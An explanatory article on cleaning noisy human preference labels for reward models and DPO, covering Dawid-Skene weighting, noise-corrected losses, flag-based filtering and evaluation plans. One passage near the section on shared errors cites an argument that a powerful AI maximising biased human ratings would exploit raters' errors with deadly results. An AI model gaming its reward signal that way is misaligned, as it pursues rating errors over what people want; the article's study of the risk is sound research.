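When several people judge the same pair, their flip rates determine how much each vote should count. Suppose A and B are equally likely to be right before anyone votes, and annotators make mistakes independently. If A is right, an annotator with flip rate ε votes for A with probability 1 − ε. If B is right, they vote for A with probability ε. A vote for A therefore multiplies the odds in A's favour by (1 − ε)/ε, and a vote for B divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each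 vote has a weight of

log((1 − ε)/ε).

The weight is 2.20 for an ε of 0.1, 0.85 for 0.3 and 0.41 for 0.4. It is zero at 0.5 and negative above that, because a label from someone who is usually wrong is evidence for the other response.

Say that annotators with flip rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 judge a pair. The first votes for A and the others for B, so the majority chooses B. The weighted total is 2.20 − 0.85 − 0.41 = 0.94 in favour of A, which gives A a 72% chance of being right. Multiplying the probabilities gives the same answer:

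(0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.72.

### Estimating reliability and the right label together

Projects usually don't know the flip rates or the right labels. In 1979 Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate both, using a procedure called expectation-maximisation. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) describes the usual version, which in its simplest form works like this:

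1. Guess the right label for each pair by majority vote.
2. Count how often each annotator departs from the guesses. This gives a first flip rate for each person.
3. Use the flip rates to weight the votes, which gives each label a probability of being right.
4. Recalculate the flip rates from those probabilities. If A has a 72% chance of being right, a vote for B counts as 0.72 of an error. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the results stop changing.

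Suppose the same three annotators judge 100 pairs. On average, all three will agree on 39, the first will dissent alone on 15, the second on 19 and the third on 27. In the first round, majority voting therefore estimates their flip rates as 0.15, 0.19 and 0.27. At those rates, the first annotator has a 33% chance of being right when the other two disagree with them. This chance rises to 42% in the second round and 46% in the third, and passes 50% in the sixth. The estimates converge to the true flip rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 without using any known correct answers.

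The procedure can infer reliability from agreement because, if annotators make mistakes independently, the one who agrees most with the others is the most reliable. Here that is the first annotator, who agrees with the second on 66% of pairs and with the third on 58%, while the second and third agree on only 54%. *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing* (2016) proves that once the estimated error rates are accurate enough, the weighted vote makes as few mistakes as any method could.

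Dawid and Skene's full method gives each annotator a separate error rate for each possible right answer. For example, an annotator who tends to pick the second response might choose it 95% of the time when it is better and 40% of the time when the first is better. Their vote for the first response multiplies the odds that it is better by 0.60/0.05 = 12, while their vote for the second multiplies its odds by only 0.95/0.40 ≈ 2.4.

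Huang, Zong and colleagues applied the method to preference data in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (July 2026). Their main dataset was MultiPref, which has 227 annotators. They treated a tie as a possible right answer and deleted pairs for which a tie was the most probable answer. They then gave more weight to pairs on which the reliable annotators agreed. The table shows how often AI judges preferred the resulting chatbot, trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to a reference model on two tests. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for response length.

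| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Deleting the least confident labels | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| New weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| New labels only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| New labels and weights | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the new labels, and the weights alone did little. Some of the improvement may have come from deleting tied pairs, since the method classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under ordinary pooling. The weights were also mild, since an evenly split pair still kept a weight of 0.5 and no pair could get more than 1.

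The results were less consistent with another starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The full method raised DPO's AlpacaEval score from 50.8% to 52.0% but lowered its Arena-Hard score from 78.2% to 77.1%. HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated all the answers in the same position in its records as one person's. The resulting reliability estimates may mix many people's habits.

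### Rating users who never judge the same pair

Chatbot users judge answers to their own questions, so there are no other votes to compare theirs with. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two answers with models of different quality. Attentive users should pick the better model's answer more often. If μ is the share of comparisons that a fully attentive user would award to the better model, and η is a user's attentiveness from 0 to 1, then

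P(user picks the better model's answer) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

If μ, the probability that a fully attentive user picks the better model, is 0.74, a half-attentive user picks it 62% of the time and one who clicks at random 50%. Expectation-maximisation estimates the spread of attentiveness across users, then uses that to estimate each person's attentiveness. The method needs some outside information about μ, because a user who picks the better model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with a μ of 0.6, or only 20% attentive with a μ of 1. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ from a few tens of comparisons that experts have labelled.

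The method was tested on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each, with a reward model used to simulate an attentive user. Keeping the 80% of users who appeared most attentive raised the trained chatbot's win rate against its starting model from 63% to 67% in one simulation and from 58% to 64% in another. When the two answers came from the same model, filtering made no difference. The best share to keep depended on how many users were careless, which a company would not know beforehand.

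The simulation leaves out real differences in taste. Someone who consistently prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look inattentive, and the filter would remove them.

### A loss that allows for reversed labels

Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so there are no votes to weigh. A noise-corrected loss uses the reward model's own scores instead. Either the annotator preferred the chosen response and recorded that correctly, or they preferred the other one and an error reversed the label. The probability of the recorded choice is the sum of these two possibilities:

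P(recorded choice) = (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ).

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this. The pull on the score gap is then

pull = (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ)σ(−Δ) / [(1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ)].

Suppose the reward model scores the rejected response 3 points higher than the chosen one, so Δ is −3. The ordinary loss pushes Δ up with a gradient of size 0.95. The corrected loss reduces this to 0.44 if ε is 0.05 and to 0.12 if ε is 0.20, because if the model's scores are right, such a label has only a 49% chance of being correct in the first case and 17% in the second.

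With an ε of 0.20, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Pull when Δ = −3 | Pull when Δ = 0 | Pull when Δ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary loss | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Softened label | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.08 |
| Loss multiplied by 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Noise-corrected loss | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The last three methods have the same effect when the model scores both responses equally. When the model's scores strongly contradict the label, only the noise-corrected loss gives the label almost no weight. This is useful if the model is right, but it can also stop a correct label from fixing one of the model's mistakes. The method is therefore safer after some ordinary training, when the scores are informative. It also assumes that errors are as likely on easy pairs as on close ones, which fits accidental clicks better than the scale parameter in economics does.

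A single ε for the whole dataset is convenient, but errors may be more common on some pairs than others. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (AAAI 2026), Xu, Ye and colleagues estimated a separate ε for each pair. They reversed up to 40% of the labels in two datasets and measured how often the trained model preferred the right response on clean test pairs. On UltraFeedback, with 40% reversed, a small model reached 70.8% with their method, 51.9% with ordinary DPO and 54.1% with the best alternative designed for noisy labels. With no added errors, their method reached 73.1% and DPO 68.2%, but the two trained chatbots had almost identical win rates (66.9% and 67.0%).

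The reversals were unusually easy to learn. A logistic formula based on features such as response length determined which labels were reversed, and Xu and colleagues then predicted the reversals with another logistic formula based on length. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.935 with the true reversal probabilities. Human errors are unlikely to follow such a simple rule.

Methods that resist random errors may fail when errors follow a pattern. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, reversed labels according to response length. When at least 20% of labels were wrong, Dr. DPO, a method designed for noisy preferences, did worse than ordinary DPO. Their own method weights pairs without estimating flip rates. It nudges the model in the direction that most reduces its average preference for the chosen responses in a batch, then gives less weight to the pairs whose preference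 shrinks most. It continued to outperform the others as length-based errors increased. With 20% random reversals on a larger model, though, it beat Dr. DPO by only 0.4 percentage points.

### Adding the mismatch flag

Xu and colleagues' formula for ε has an obvious place for a mismatch flag:

ε = σ(w₀ + w₁ × flag + other predictors).

The flag is 1 for a flagged choice and 0 otherwise. In the earlier example, 60% of flagged choices and 10% of unflagged ones were wrong. Setting w₀ to −2.20 and w₁ to 2.60 reproduces those rates. A project could also add the size of the score gap, whether the reason was specific or generic, and the annotator's record on golden questions as inputs.

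Xu and colleagues used the responses' length, their probability under the language model, and their scores as predictors. Each would have the same value if the annotator had chosen the other response, so these predictors can identify pairs that are hard to judge but not which response is right. A mismatch flag could provide that information because it depends on the recorded choice.

None of the methods tested here used written reasons. HelpSteer2's weighted loss used the stated strength of each preference, and Huang and colleagues' comparison with deletion used stated confidence. So the benefit of adding flags based on reasons is still a prediction.

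A flag can also change a weighted vote. In the earlier example, a flag multiplies the odds of an error by 6. For the annotator with a flip rate of 0.1, that raises ε to 0.4 and cuts the weight of their vote from 2.20 to 0.41. If this annotator's vote for A is flagged and the other two votes are as reliable as before, A's chance of being right falls from 72% to 30%.

The best way to set w₀ and w₁ is to recheck random samples of flagged and unflagged choices. If 120 of 200 flagged choices are wrong, the 95% interval for ε is about 0.53 to 0.67. If 30 of 50 are wrong, the interval widens to about 0.46 to 0.74, so it's still possible that fewer than half of all flagged choices are wrong.

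An estimated flip rate ε above 0.5 reverses the direction of training. At an ε of 0.6, with the two responses scored equally, the corrected loss pushes the model towards the rejected response with a gradient of magnitude 0.10. A reversed label at that flip rate carries only 4% as much information as a clean one, so using it gains little and risks teaching the model an error. It is safer to cap ε at 0.5, which removes the label's influence, and ask the annotator again if there is time. Automatic reversal makes sense only for the kinds of choices that rechecks show are nearly always wrong, such as those where the annotator gave a specific reason that clearly describes the other response.

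Estimating ε and the scores together carries another risk. Reversing every score and replacing every ε with 1 − ε leaves the probability of the recorded choices unchanged, so we cannot tell from the labels alone which version is right. Xu and colleagues reduced this risk with a warm-up stage that fitted the flip rates using what the language model had already learned. With 20% of labels reversed, the warm-up raised accuracy from 83.2% to 96.8% in one set-up. Rechecked choices would provide a more reliable starting point.

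### Why shared errors survive

Suppose five annotators judge 100 pairs. On 70 pairs, they all choose the right response. On the other 30, the same four choose a longer but worse response, and the fifth chooses correctly. Majority voting gives the four a flip rate of 0 and the fifth a flip rate of 0.30, when the true rates are 0.30 and 0. Dawid and Skene's method starts from these estimates and leaves them unchanged. A project that removed the annotator who disagreed most would lose the only reliable one.

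The other methods have the same problem. Deleting split votes removes few of these pairs if nearly everyone makes the same mistake, and a softened label from a four-to-one vote still favours the wrong response. A noise-corrected loss does not help once the reward model has learned to score long answers higher, because its scores then match the wrong labels. Mismatch flags may miss these pairs, since the same bias can shape both an annotator's scores and their reasons. Golden questions catch the error only if their answers come from someone who does not share it.

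More data cannot solve this. If r is a response's real quality and b is the extra value that annotators give it for length, their choices follow

P(A chosen over B) = σ((r_A + b_A) − (r_B + b_B)).

However many labels we collect, we can learn only the sum of r and b from them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that checking whether annotators agree would not remove a bias that the whole workforce shares. Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further in a passage debated in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, arguing that the best predictor of human ratings must also predict the raters' systematic errors, and that a powerful AI trained to maximise those ratings would be deadly. One participant questions why a reward model that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction should be catastrophic. Another replies that the danger lies in the situations where ratings can be very far from what people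 want.

Separating r from b requires information beyond the annotators' choices. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for what annotators are likely to know and how well they can judge, and reports that the resulting reward models give more weight to factual accuracy. How well this adjustment works depends on how accurate its assumptions about the annotators are. Checking responses against a source gives direct evidence about r, and comparing choices on pairs with the same content but different lengths does the same for b.

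## Checking that the cleaned data trains a better model

After deleting or down-weighting suspect labels, a team still has to check whether the cleaned data trains a better model. Annotator agreement and accuracy on held-out comparisons are convenient measures, but both can be misleading.

### Agreement rises whatever the labels are worth

If five annotators each judge every pair by tossing a coin, at least three will always pick the same response. A project that keeps only the three most similar answers per pair will therefore report perfect agreement on data that contains no information.

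Several published agreement figures were calculated after a selection of this kind. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues raised Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, from 0.489 to 0.878 by deleting disagreements. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports a rise from 0.465 to 0.706 for the earlier helpfulness scores. Some of that rise may be a real improvement, because at least two people had reviewed each annotation. But the project had also kept only the three closest answers and removed annotators who often disagreed with the rest, and kappa can't separate these effects. When Zhang and colleagues included the disagreements that the project had set aside, kappa was 0.389.

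A fairer test keeps one annotator's answer out of the selection. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies this test to HelpSteer3. For each comparison with at least three judgements, it sets one judgement aside and keeps the comparison only if the others all favour the same response. It then checks whether the held-out judgement favours that response too. The results support using the strength of a preference as evidence of what another annotator would choose. A second check reused the annotations behind the combined label and got 100% agreement at every strength, which the paper rightly doesn't count as independent evidence. The coin-tossers would score 50% on the fairer test, but annotators who share a bias would still do well.

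### Accuracy hides damage

Wu tested how much damage accuracy reveals by reversing some of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF at random and training reward models on the result. The 8,552 test comparisons kept their original labels. For the smaller of two models, an 86-million-parameter network called DeBERTa, the results were:

| Training labels reversed | Loss of accuracy | Test pairs on which the model's preference changed |
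| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

With 10% of labels reversed, the model changed its preference on about 11% of pairs, but a developer looking only at accuracy would probably not notice. About 6.1% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only about 0.9 percentage points. Retraining on the same labels from a different random start would also change some preferences, so the reversed labels may not account for all of the changes.

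Comparing two models pair by pair is better than comparing their overall accuracies. On Wu's test set, those percentages correspond to roughly 520 pairs that got worse and 445 that got better, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors. Wu found that such a paired test detected 10% reversal in 64% of comparisons and 20% reversal in all of them. Wu notes that developers rarely have a model trained on clean labels to compare with. But a project that has trained one model before cleaning and another after it can compare those two.

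The reward margin, the average lead of the chosen response over the rejected one, fell much faster than accuracy. Reversing 16% of the labels halved it for DeBERTa, and reversing 33% halved it for Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model. Wu treats this as a loss of signal, but some of the drop is expected in a well-fitted model, because random reversals should shrink a response's lead without changing which response is ahead, as in the opening section's example. Smaller scores have less influence in reinforcement learning if the penalty for straying from the starting model stays the same, but a developer can lower that penalty. A shrinking margin therefore helps detect noise but is a poor measure of how much harm the noise does.

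A stronger correlation between a response's score and its length is another useful warning sign. The correlation rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. With 50% reversed, the labels contained no information, but the model still tended to rank longer responses higher.

Wu also tested using the damaged models to select responses. A chatbot wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest from groups of up to 64. The model trained on unreversed labels then scored the picks. Selecting with a model trained on unreversed labels raised this score by 0.335, while selecting with the 50% model didn't raise it. Yet the 50% model's own scores for its picks kept rising as it had more responses to choose from. Even random scores would do this, because the highest of 64 random numbers is usually higher than the highest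 of two. A rise in a reward model's own scores is therefore not evidence that its picks are improving.

The judge in this experiment was also trained on HH-RLHF, so it learned the dataset's mistakes and any preference for length. The experiment measures how far the damaged models depart from the undamaged one, which may differ from how much worse people would find their picks.

### What ten more points of noise cost

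Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) reported in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* that raising the noise rate by 10 percentage points could lower performance by 30 points. The two studies measured different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict Wu's loss of 0.9.

Gao and colleagues used a large reward model to label pairs of responses and treated its labels as correct. They then added errors to the labels and trained a small language model on them with DPO. They measured performance as the share of test prompts on which the trained model's response scored higher than its starting version's, according to the same reward model. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering requests for help.

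The loss of up to 30 points occurred only when more than 40% of labels were wrong. Below 30%, ten more percentage points of noise lowered performance by less than 10 points. Wu's accuracy figures also fall most steeply near 50%, where the labels stop containing any information. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, training still did more good than harm with 45% of labels wrong. A project that expects 10% to 20% of its labels to be wrong could therefore gain much less from cleaning than the 30-point figure suggests.

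### The dilemma of close pairs

Mismatch flags based on scores fall mostly on close pairs, where they are least likely to indicate a mistake. But if mistakes on close pairs are unusually harmful, a project shouldn't ignore these flags.

Another of Wu's experiments provides the evidence for unusual damage. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins changed DeBERTa's preference on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for reversing the 30% with the largest margins and 20% for random reversals.

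This result is strange because reversing labels on clear pairs should do more harm. If two responses are equally good, the label is close to random, so reversing it should change almost nothing. Wu doesn't explain how the margins were calculated, and the experiment reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas real labeling errors are mixed with correct labels. Gao and colleagues tested a more realistic version, in which closer pairs were more likely to be mislabeled. At the same overall noise rate, these errors did about as much harm as random ones. The claim that errors on close pairs do the most harm therefore needs another test before anyone designs a cleaning method around it.

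Better evidence shows that judgement varies on close pairs. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, had GPT-4 judge 512 HH-RLHF pairs 12 times each. Among the 20% of pairs with the smallest gap in reward scores, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 12 times for less than 40%, and it agreed with the human label less than half the time. Among the 20% with the largest gap, it gave the same answer every time for more than half, and it agreed with the human label 83% of the time. Asking a model to recheck close pairs would therefore do very little to establish which labels are correct.

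Deleting all close pairs avoids the problem but discards many sound labels. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, deleting them still helped when errors were concentrated on close pairs, even though the best threshold removed over half the data. It didn't help against random reversals, because a small score gap doesn't help identify which labels were recorded wrongly. Their filter also used the reward model that had supplied the correct labels, and real projects have no such model. A project that uses mismatch flags should measure their accuracy separately on close and clear pairs, and set different weights for the two.

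### Cleaning can make a model worse

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. They trained Llama-3-8B on the original and cleaned versions of each, then had a separate reward model score the responses. Eight of the 13 methods lowered the average score on HelpSteer2, and ten did on UltraFeedback. Only one method beat the original data on all four datasets. It deleted every label that at least four of six reward models disagreed with.

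Deleting suspect labels generally worked better than reversing them. Source-Aware Cleaning reverses only the labels that the whole committee rejected. This raised the score on HH-RLHF from 6.00 to 6.84 but lowered the score on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, from 6.32 to 3.20.

Yeh and Li also report how often GPT-4o judged the new model's response at least as good as the original model's. On UltraFeedback this was above 50% for all 13 methods, including the ten that lowered the reward score. But the measure counts a tie as a success, so if a fifth of comparisons are ties, two equally good models will each get 60%. The result of 77 out of 100 for Source-Aware Cleaning has the same weakness. It is better to count a tie as half a win, so that equally good models get 50%.

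Even the best method's success doesn't prove that the labels it deleted were wrong. When Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 comparisons it had marked, they found many poor prompts, such as greetings and vague questions, and some correct labels. Removing those prompts may have helped even if their labels were correct. The baseline was also the full dataset, not one with labels deleted at random, so the result can't show whether the method chose labels better than chance would.

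Lin and colleagues compared their selection with random selections of the same size. However, one of their main measures was "calibrated accuracy", an estimate of how often the model is right, calculated from the model's own score gaps. Training on pairs with large gaps could raise this estimate without making the model right more often. They also report that the resulting chatbots did better in comparisons judged by GPT-4, which is stronger evidence.

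The benefit of cleaning can also depend on the training method. Huang and colleagues applied their reliability estimates to HelpSteer2 and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO and two of its variants, SimPO and IPO. The model's length-corrected AlpacaEval score rose by 3.0 points with DPO, 11.7 with SimPO and less than 0.1 with IPO. SimPO had done badly on the original labels, so it had more room to improve. A project should therefore test its cleaned data with the training method it plans to use.

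### A test plan

Suppose a project has 20,000 labels with written reasons, and its reader has flagged 4,000 of them. The project can first run the planted-error test described earlier, using 1,000 comparisons on which careful annotators agree and reversing the recorded choice in 200 of them. If the reader flags 120 of the reversed choices and 80 of the other 800, then 120 of its 200 flags are correct, a precision of 60%. It has also caught 120 of the 200 wrong choices, a recall of 60%, with a 95% interval of about 53% to 67%. Both figures may be too optimistic for close comparisons, because careful annotators agree mostly on clear ones.

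The project also checks real labels, using 300 flagged and 300 unflagged comparisons drawn at random. Each comparison's original annotator judges it again without seeing the flag or their earlier choice, and three other people judge it too. At 50 cents per judgement, the rate in Ghafouri and colleagues' cost example, these 2,400 judgements cost $1,200. The project then interprets the answers as in the earlier procedure for flagged choices.

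Suppose 180 of the sampled flagged choices and 30 of the sampled unflagged ones are wrong. Across the whole dataset, that suggests 2,400 wrong choices with a flag and 1,600 without one, so recall is again 60%. The error rate among unflagged choices could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 13%. Because there are 16,000 unflagged labels, this uncertainty alone moves the estimate of recall between about 54% and 68%.

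The project then trains a model on each of four datasets:

| Training data | Labels left | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 20,000 | Starting point |
| Flagged labels removed | 16,000 | Tests the flags |
| Random labels removed | 16,000 | Shows the effect of having less data |
| Unflagged labels removed, equally close pairs | 16,000 | Shows the effect of losing close pairs |

If removing flagged labels works no better than removing unflagged labels from equally close comparisons, the flags only mark hard comparisons, which a reward model could find without written reasons. A project that down-weights labels can run the same test by giving the reduced weights to random labels instead. It should train each version several times, with a new random selection each time, because results vary from run to run.

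For the final comparison, people judge the models' responses to new prompts that have not been through the cleaning. Cleaning the test set by the same rule would hide the rule's mistakes. If the rule wrongly removes blunt answers, for example, the test would no longer contain the cases where the model got worse. The judges should not include the language model that read the reasons or any reward model that helped set the flags.

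With 800 prompts, the project has about an 80% chance of detecting that one model wins 55% of the time. Detecting a 52% win rate with the same probability takes about 4,900 prompts. Held-out labels are cheaper, but errors in them shrink the measured difference in accuracy. If 20% of the test labels are wrong at random, a real gain of 3 points in accuracy is measured as 1.8 points.

The project should also check whose labels it removed, because Yeh and Li warn that automatic cleaning can remove minority views. Comparing the share of flagged labels by language, country or age is a sensible start, but it can miss a change in opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted which annotators were inconsistent, but the inconsistent ones gave lower harm ratings. Removing them could make the data stricter while barely changing the mix of ages and backgrounds.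 The project should therefore compare how often the labels favour refusals, longer answers or blunt ones before and after cleaning. If one group loses far more labels than others, rechecking 200 of its flagged choices would show whether its members made more mistakes or the reader misunderstood their reasons.

### What is still untested

Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by annotators' self-consistency improves reward models. Huang and colleagues published encouraging results the same year, but they estimated reliability from agreement with other people. An annotator can be perfectly self-consistent and still disagree with everyone else, so those results don't settle the question.

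Flags based on written reasons also remain untested in training. HelpSteer2-Preference already contains such reasons, so a team could try much of this plan without collecting new ones. But its makers have removed many of the disagreements, so the team would need to plant errors or start from the individual choices.
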